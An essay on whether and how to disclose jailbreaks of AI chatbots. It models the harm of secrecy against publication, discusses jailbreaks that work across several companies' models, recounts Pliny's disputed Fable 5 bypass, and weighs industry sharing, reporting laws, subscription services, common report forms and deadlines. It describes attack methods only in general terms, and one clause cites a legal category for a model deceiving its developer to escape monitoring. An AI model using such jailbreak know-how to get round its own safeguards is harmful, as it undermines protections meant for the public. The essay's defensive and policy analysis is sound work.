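Publishing a jailbreak would give the technique to everyone immediately, so that argument against secrecy may be weaker than it sounds. Whether secrecy or publication is worse depends on how much harm each does and how long that harm lasts.

Suppose a jailbreak does one unit of harm per month if a few attackers have it and three units if it is public, and that publication embarrasses the developer into a complete fix within one month. Publication then does three units of harm in total. With secrecy, the expected harm in each month is the chance that somebody has found the technique by then, which is 0.10 in the first month, 0.19 in the second, 0.27 in the third, and so on. This adds up to about 1.8 units over six months and 3.5 over nine, so six months of secrecy does less harm than publication, but nine months does more.

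The table repeats the calculation for other rates. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of rediscovery each month | Someone has it after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Secrecy does more harm if the private fix takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 22% | 18 months |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 9 months |
| 30% | 66% | 88% | 99% | 5 months |

The time to a public fix matters too. If publication leads to a fix in two months instead of one, it causes six units of harm, and at a 10% monthly rate secrecy does less harm unless the private fix takes at least 13 months. If publication doesn't speed up the fix at all, secrecy always does less harm in this example. The case for publishing a working prompt therefore depends on publicity speeding up the fix, or on benefits the calculation leaves out, such as what other researchers learn.

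An incomplete fix strengthens the case for secrecy. Suppose the fix stops only 90% of the harm. Publication then causes three units of harm in the first month and 0.3 in each of the other eleven, or 6.3 over the year. Keeping the technique private leads to about 5.5 units even if the developer takes the whole year to fix it. With a complete fix, publication would cause only three units, so the same delay would make secrecy the worse choice. The harm from publication has no clear end, because everyone who saw the published prompt can go on adapting it.

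Rescorla and Swire both wrote about flaws that a patch could close. If a flaw has no complete patch, a finder who agrees to wait for one before publishing may never publish. This is a reason to set a date for publishing something about the flaw, even if the prompt itself stays secret.

If a technique works on two equally capable models, attackers can use it until both companies have fixed it. A fast fix at one company achieves little if the finder never tells the other, because the second company must then discover the problem for itself, which could easily take longer than nine months. Telling the second company privately would solve most of this problem without informing attackers.

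Assuming a constant monthly rate of rediscovery is also too simple. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. Jailbreaks might follow a similar pattern, since many people attack a new model in its first days. If so, a developer that takes a month to read a report misses the period when much of the risk occurs.

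Nobody seems to have measured the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. If the 12.7% for software covered a single year, it would correspond to about 1.1% a month, below the lowest rate in the table. The rate for jailbreaks could be higher, because trying a prompt takes little effort and attackers can automate the search. It probably also varies with the safeguards. Davies says his team needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months after the one that took 10 minutes.

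Attackers don't need to rediscover a particular jailbreak, however, because any technique that works well enough will do. Swire accepted a similar point in a comment on Shostack's blog, where he agreed that there is less reason for secrecy if hackers need only sufficient information rather than the best. Publishing a jailbreak adds little danger if people can already break the model in 10 minutes, but it could add a great deal if the model has resisted everyone so far.

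### Do jailbreaks carry over between models?

Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, which weakens the case for reporting them to only one company. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who also runs the testing company Gray Swan AI, discusses jailbreaks that people found on small, freely downloadable models and that then worked on leading systems. This transfer between models also makes rediscovery more likely, because an attacker can develop a technique on his own computer, where nobody monitors or bans him, and try it on a protected model only when it is ready.

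0DIN tested one technique on models from four companies. The technique scored about 64 on xAI's Grok 2, 82 on Cohere's Command R and 83 on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to CybersecTools' *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak*. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored 65 on one date and 91 on another, so small differences between the companies may not be meaningful. But a report to only one company would have left the other three with the same weakness.

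Some jailbreaks also keep working from one version of a model to the next, though fewer do as safeguards improve. 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN sells access to its research and a tool for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that old jailbreaks still matter, but the decline it reported runs against that interest.

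A jailbreak that works on one model won't necessarily work on another, especially one of the best-protected models. Davies says that his team might need 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and five hours for another's. Protection also varies by subject within a model. In one case, his team took about five hours to get harmful help with biology and about 10 minutes in other harmful areas. A technique that works on every company's model for scams may therefore fail on most of them for biological weapons, where developers have invested more in protection. Rivals are most likely to stay exposed on less protected subjects, where publishing a jailbreak usually also does less harm.

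Researchers have warned the affected companies before publishing attacks that transfer between models. The best-known example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper that Fredrikson co-wrote. In June 2026, Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with that class of attacks. He thought its Constitutional Classifiers were relevant, but he didn't have a clear answer. The method had been public for three years, yet even a well-informed outsider couldn't tell whether one of the main developers had solved the problem, so a developer that wants credit for a fix has to publish something about the fix too.

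### Pliny's disclosures

The best-known person who publishes jailbreaks is anonymous and goes by Pliny the Liberator. He has found ways past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Grok and earlier versions of Claude. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing Time, says that he began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings. If that is right, the companies could have kept some of his early jailbreaks private by answering him. He has since worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. He runs an online community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together, and says he wants people to understand the risks before criminals exploit them.

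Less than 48 hours after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny announced on X that he had got past its safeguards. He posted example answers about hacking and chemistry, and a text he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic disputed the claim, telling SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to get dangerous content.

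Schneier (2026) wrote without qualification in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. His short post adds no evidence. The dispute remains unresolved, and part of it may be about which model wrote the answers. Infobae reports that Pliny's methods included a modified version of Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable 5 passes blocked requests, so some of the posted answers may have come from Opus 4.8.

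Anthropic defines a "true jailbreak" more strictly than is usual. The company told SecurityWeek that a jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By that standard, a prompt that gets a forbidden but harmless answer doesn't count. This definition makes sense for deciding how urgent a report is, but it also lets a developer deny that a jailbreak exists when outsiders can see that a safeguard failed.

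It is unclear whether Pliny's post helped any attackers. Trim said he had adapted part of his hacking tool from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, though Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report whether the text came from Pliny. Keeping the prompt secret might not have stopped Trim, since Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts.

The post also had less effect on the government than some people assumed. Most accounts attribute Fable 5's withdrawal to Amazon's private report, though 0DIN calls the post the immediate cause. The post started an argument online, but the worldwide shutdown came after Amazon's report, so reporting privately to a company and its government doesn't necessarily lead to a calmer response.

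In July, Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all models, and this time he withheld it. It is unclear whether he has reported it to the developers or whether any of them has fixed it. If his claim is true, withholding the technique was probably the right choice, because no developer would have had a fix ready and attackers could have used it on any model. But an announcement without details gives outsiders almost nothing to learn from, and they can't tell whether the discovery is major or exaggerated. Other people also learn from it that there may be something to find.

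### Publishing part of a jailbreak

A finder can publish some details of a jailbreak and withhold the rest. Byrden (2004) raised this objection to Swire in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, pointing out that supporters of disclosure don't recommend revealing every detail. The table lists some options for disclosing a jailbreak.

| What becomes public | What outsiders can learn | What they still can't do |
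|---|---|---|
| The kind of flaw and the defence, without the prompt | Which part of a safeguard failed and how to strengthen it | Check that the jailbreak worked or that the defence stops it |
| The kind of flaw, the affected models and the severity, with prompts for subscribers only | Which companies share a weakness; subscribers can also test their own systems | Repeat the test without a subscription |
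| The full technique, after a fix | How the technique worked, and whether it still works elsewhere | Learn from it while the repair is under way |
| Only the date of the report and the date of the fix | How quickly the developer responds | Find out what went wrong |

Publishing the kind of flaw and the defence against it probably lets others learn the most for the least risk. Anthropic did this for its older classifiers in January 2026. Another company could check its own classifiers for the same weaknesses without seeing any participant's prompt. Independent researchers benefit less, because they can study the idea but have to rely on Anthropic's account of how well the defence works unless they rebuild the attack themselves.

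It can be hard to describe a jailbreak without giving it away. A software advisory can say that a program mishandles malformed images and still leave an attacker with a lot of work, but a jailbreak may be so simple that one sentence is enough to reconstruct it. 0DIN keeps the full prompts for the technique it tested on four companies' models behind a subscription, but its public description already gives a competent reader most of what they need. 0DIN rated the technique's severity as low, so publishing the description may do little harm. A biology jailbreak would need a much vaguer description, perhaps one that names only the part of the safeguard that failed.

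Selling jailbreak prompts to subscribers keeps them from casual readers while letting companies test their own products. How safe this is depends on who can subscribe. Charging for access also favours companies with a security budget over academics, who may be the most likely to find a general explanation for why the prompts work.

Waiting for a fix before publishing a jailbreak works well if the fix is complete. If the fix is partial, somebody should first check whether the technique still works in altered form or on other companies' models. Even a model's retirement doesn't make publication safe, since 0DIN found that some catalogued jailbreaks still worked on newer versions of Claude. A finder could instead publish the general idea after a few months and the exact prompt much later, or never. Most researchers would lose little, because they usually need to know why a technique works and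 can write harmless examples to study it.

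## How could others learn from a privately reported jailbreak?

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can pass it to other developers or to a government, but it seldom has to, and the public rarely learns whether it did. Six of the largest companies have agreed to share jailbreaks confidentially, and Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant ones. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York generally require a report only after serious harm, so a jailbreak that hurt nobody can stay private. Researchers have proposed several ways to share the lessons more widely, and one of them, a common report form, already exists as a demonstration.

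### Other developers

The main known channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, as well as threats from attackers and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum limits it to major risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that only produces scam messages probably falls outside the agreement.

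If someone emails Anthropic a universal jailbreak for biology, Anthropic can reproduce it and send it to the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum. Google could then try it on Gemini, train a classifier on variations of it, or add it to the tests that future models must pass. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security, so Google presumably couldn't use the jailbreak in advertising against Claude. But the agreement is voluntary, and Anthropic could keep the report to itself.

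A bounty's NDA binds only the participant, so the developer running the bounty could share a technique with OpenAI through the Forum even though the participant who found it is not allowed to.

Outsiders can see very little of what the agreement has achieved. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories", among other things. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared or give an example of a weakness that one company reported and another fixed. The sharing may work well, but the only evidence comes from the Forum, which the companies set up.

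Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *FLARE-AI*. They studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. They consulted 49 experts, including one from the Forum, between June and August 2025, so they may have missed later exchanges, and a confidential channel would leave little evidence for them to find.

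Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum don't receive the reports that members share through it. The technique 0DIN tested worked on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Cohere, but only Google and OpenAI are members, so a report shared through the Forum would not have reached xAI or Cohere. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it still described this as future work.

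### Governments

In June, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but it didn't say which agency. CAISI would be an obvious choice, since it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

An institute that tests several companies' models can notice when a technique works on more than one of them. The UK's AISI has jailbroken every leading model it has tested, so it probably has one of the best collections of jailbreaks outside the companies. It is unclear whether its agreements with developers allow it to warn one company about a technique it used against another. If they do, AISI could warn companies outside the Forum without publishing anything.

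Anthropic also promised to take part in a new government clearinghouse, but it was designed for software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. The executive order that created it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June to set it up with the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and other officials. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them, and help distribute patches. Companies join voluntarily. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and its clause on the clearinghouse doesn't mention CAISI or the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is part.

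If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the clearinghouse could help get the flaw fixed. Others would have to learn about the jailbreak itself through another channel. Officials could decide to handle the flaw and the jailbreak together, since an attacker who still has the jailbreak may use it to find another flaw, but the order doesn't require them to.

The order also asks officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Officials may share their classified assessments of the models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This could eventually help some outsiders, though probably not the general public.

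### Does the law require a report?

Suppose an outsider privately reports a jailbreak that gets a released model to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer confirms that it works, and nobody has used it to hurt anyone. The table shows the wording that determines whether the developer has to report it to an authority as an incident.

| Rules | Deciding words | Does the developer have to report it? |
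|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident "directly or indirectly leads to" death or certain other serious harms | Probably not as an incident |
| California's SB 53 | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely California's definition, after amendment | Probably not |
| RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it in June 2025 | "The critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" | Perhaps |

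California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which its law defines in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or by the developer losing control of the model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring. It doesn't fit a jailbreak either, because in a jailbreak the user tricks the model.

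New York's original bill came closer to covering a jailbreak that caused no harm. It counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons arguably meets both conditions. The amended law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California does, but its narrower definition means they will have fewer to report.

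Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the AI Act. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on the harm. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, but jailbreaking a chatbot with a prompt isn't a cybersecurity breach.

Another part of the code may matter more, because through it the EU's AI Office might learn of a jailbreak that nobody had misused. A developer that signs the code has to give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to believe this justification no longer holds. If the justification depends on classifiers that block help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak could undermine it and so require an update. A narrow jailbreak, or one the developer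 had already fixed, probably wouldn't.

The public might not learn much from a legal report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The summary is unlikely to contain enough detail for other developers to test their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. It argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with minor reports, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty. These concerns are reasonable, given how many jailbreaks people find. But the Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and its own voluntary channel is closed to the public.

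The Forum cites aviation as an industry to learn from, and US aviation handles near misses more openly. Pilots and other staff can voluntarily send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. This lets people outside the industry learn from voluntary reports. Jailbreak reports would need more editing, though, because removing identifying details would leave in the technique, which may be dangerous.

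### Selling jailbreaks to subscribers

A finder can also sell a jailbreak to an intermediary. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, owns 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in many companies' AI models. 0DIN pays researchers according to a flaw's severity and impact, and coordinates disclosure with the affected companies.

0DIN's paying customers can read about a flaw long before the public does. 0DIN says they get "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that the developers use to fix their systems. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 published reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% are public. The published entries describe the kind of trick, its severity and its highest test score.

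The Zero Day Initiative buys software flaws, and its parent company gives customers filters that block attacks using them. The Zero Day Initiative says that customers get only a generic description of a filter until the flaw becomes public, so they are protected without knowing how the attack works. By contrast, 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* offers security teams packs of test attacks that they can run with their own tools. A company that has built a product on somebody else's model may need these to find out whether its product is vulnerable. But the risk of a leak grows with each customer that has working prompts.

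0DIN also sells attack-detection tools, which are closer to the Zero Day Initiative's filters. For people who can't pay, it offers a free scanner with 179 test attacks in 35 groups. Academics and small companies can test with it, but it doesn't let them check what is in the hidden reports.

0DIN claimed in a post on 16 June that eleven of its catalogued jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, without identifying them, describing the help they produced, or saying whether Anthropic had received them. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. Both companies could be right, because a jailbreak can work very well without being very dangerous. 0DIN rates the first ten jailbreaks on its public list as low in severity, even though six of them have a top test score of 100.

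If the claim is true, the reason the eleven still worked matters more than their number. Anthropic may never have received them, in which case better sharing would have helped. Or it may have known about them but been unable to block them, or decided they weren't worth blocking. 0DIN could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing when it told Anthropic about each jailbreak, without revealing any prompts.

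### One form for every developer

Someone whose jailbreak works on several models has to report it to each company separately, and the forms differ widely. Among the 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*, OpenAI's public security bounty has four required fields, while CISA's form has at least 18. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know which channels existed or which applied to a particular flaw.

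*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard flaw report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone it affects. FLARE-AI is a working version of the form, with software that sends the report to several recipients at once. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

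The researcher who got both ChatGPT and Claude to write convincing scam messages, which no bounty covers, could use the FLARE-AI form. The table shows the form's main parts, with invented answers.

| Part of the report | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Has the flaw already caused harm? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes, so she gets further questions about malicious use |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No; if it did, she would get advice on which authority to contact and couldn't continue |
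| Affected systems | ChatGPT and Claude, with the model versions and whether she used the websites or another product |
| Description | The kind of request that gets through, how often it works, and how to reproduce it |
| Possible policy violation | Fraud; the form gives her links to the relevant policies |
| Possible harm | People who receive the messages could lose money |
| Recipients | OpenAI and Anthropic, which the software suggests; she adds Google because she suspects that Gemini has the same weakness |

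The software turns her answers into a machine-readable report, which she can download or send to the recipients she has chosen. OpenAI can sort it automatically by model and type of flaw, and Google can test Gemini without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic to share anything. The version and product details should save all three companies time, since most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

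The form doesn't require the companies to pay her, tell her whether they have fixed the jailbreak, or agree on a date when she may publish it. A coordination centre with its own staff could ask for an answer from a company that hasn't replied and help several companies agree on a date. CERT/CC already does this for software flaws and accepts reports about AI systems, so it may be a better starting point than a new organisation.

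The form helps least with the jailbreaks developers fear most, because NDAs would still stop participants in the biology bounties from submitting reports to it. Developers would have to change the NDAs or submit the reports themselves.

The public would learn about the jailbreak only if a recipient, such as an incident database, published part of the report. A jailbreak could also leak from any of the organisations that received it. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so the software doesn't store reports by default. They also worry that small developers may struggle to connect the software to their own systems.

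Recipients may object to the extra work. In the consultations, people who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The Frontier Model Forum warns more generally that sharing too much gives participants "low-value noise". A finder could send a doubtful jailbreak to a dozen companies in a minute, and each company might then spend an hour on it. The form could therefore become a nuisance if recipients had no way to limit careless reports.

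OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI. By mid-2026, it had a public demonstration, and several organisations had promised to connect their systems to it. Security researchers had used early versions to write reports about real flaws they had found. But Longpre and colleagues left measuring FLARE-AI's effect on the number of reports and the speed of triage to future work.

### An independent panel

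A common form doesn't help much if the developer reads the report and decides nothing is wrong. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, suggest letting someone else review that decision.

Under their proposal, the developer first publishes a document that states what the AI system is meant to do and which weaknesses the developer doesn't intend to fix. Someone who finds a flaw submits at least one input and the output that the AI system shouldn't have produced. The developer checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour contradicts the published document. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can review the developer's confidential evidence without showing it to the finder. Once the developer or the panel accepts a flaw, the reporting system keeps the examples and retests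 them regularly, because a flaw can return in a later version.

A panel would have suited the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5, which outsiders couldn't read. It could have read the report, tested the technique on harder code and published a conclusion without revealing the technique. But it would have had to work quickly, because the government acted within days of the model's release.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated purpose and limits, so a developer could keep jailbreaks from counting as flaws by stating that its safeguards may fail. To prevent this, they propose a rule that brings widespread uses within the document's scope even if the developer left them out. The rule might work for a model that millions of people use for medical advice, but it is less helpful for jailbreaks because few people would call weapon-making a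 common use. A developer that advertises strong safeguards would find it harder to deny that a jailbreak is a flaw, since the finder could cite its claims.

A public list, similar to the CVE list for software, would show outsiders which flaws a developer or the panel had accepted. The stored examples could include working jailbreak prompts, so the panel would need security almost as good as the developer's. Developers are likely to object to losing the final decision, and Cattell and colleagues expected an argument about it.

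A public contest in August 2024 tried part of the idea. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) reports that 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could earn money by showing that its documentation needed correcting. The panel that judged their reports represented the developer's own safety programme, so the contest tested whether outsiders could report flaws against a published document, but not whether a developer would accept an independent ruling. None of the leading developers seems to have agreed to an independent panel for jailbreaks.

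### Publication dates

A publication deadline lets outsiders learn something about a jailbreak even if the developer never answers the report. Deadlines have already worked for at least one flaw in a model. Cattell and colleagues recount that Google researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. Transluce's disclosure policy already allows publication after a deadline for universal jailbreaks.

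Jailbreaks need rules for partial fixes, and software security already has some. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* usually gives a company 120 days, but it sets shorter deadlines when a patch is incomplete or faulty. The company then gets 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are exploiting or are about to exploit, 60 days for a serious flaw if the first patch gives some protection, and 90 days for other flaws.

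Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, a researcher who reports a jailbreak on 1 March might be allowed to publish which kind of safeguard failed after 90 days, on 30 May. If she finds on 10 June that the technique works again after a small change, the developer would have 60 days, until 9 August, to improve the fix before she could publish more detail. The prompt itself could stay private for longer if it gives dangerous help with biology.

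The rule should limit the number of extensions, because somebody can nearly always find another variation. If each variation started a new 60-day period, the researcher might never be free to publish. A fixed final date would prevent this, but she would then sometimes publish information about a weakness that the developer couldn't fix. Developers will object most strongly when the weakness involves biology, and with good reason if she wants to publish more than a general description.

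### Counting jailbreaks that work on several models

Developers publish few totals about jailbreaks, perhaps partly because the first to do so could look worse than its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum could avoid this problem by publishing combined figures for all six members. It could report how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how many worked on more than one company's models, and how long the slowest company took to fix each of those.

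Only a body that receives reports from several companies can easily produce the second figure. If most shared jailbreaks worked on only one company's models, reporting privately to that company would be less of a problem than it seems. The case for a common form or a coordination centre would be strong if most worked on all six. The other developers could also see how much they were missing by staying outside the Forum.

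Publishing totals would reveal very little, unless they were so small that readers could connect a particular jailbreak with a particular company. Companies might still share fewer jailbreaks if each one increased a number that journalists would quote. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties or competitive harm. It could reduce the pressure by reporting ranges or waiting a year to publish. So far, its public updates contain no such figures.

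### Access for researchers

Researchers can answer some questions only by studying the jailbreaks themselves. An academic who wants to know why one technique works on four companies' models can't find out from a total number of reports, and may not be able to rely on one developer's description. Developers or the Forum could let selected researchers study an archive of reported jailbreaks, including the failed attempts.

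A university could confirm who the researcher is and take responsibility for her conduct, as some supporters of a safe harbour have proposed for access to models. She would work on a secure system, with the biological questions and the most dangerous answers removed. Before publication, a reviewer could ask her to remove details that would help an attacker, but couldn't block a paper just because it embarrassed a company.

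Giving researchers access to an archive of jailbreaks would probably teach outsiders more than any of the other proposals, because they could compare techniques across companies and test a developer's explanation of a failure. It also carries the greatest risk of a leak. One stolen password could expose hundreds of working jailbreaks, and a researcher would remember a simple technique even if she couldn't copy the prompt. Removing jailbreaks that still work would make the archive much safer, but less useful for studying current models.

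Developers may also resist telling outsiders how their classifiers work, and researchers may distrust an archive if developers choose who can use it. An independent body could choose instead, though it would need developers to share the jailbreaks.

Existing arrangements cover parts of this. AISI and CAISI have close access to some developers' safeguards, and 0DIN's customers can study jailbreaks from several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish. These could include material for academics, but the Forum intends to extend its sharing agreement to other leading AI companies first. As of late 2026, no developer seems to have opened an archive of privately reported jailbreaks to independent researchers.
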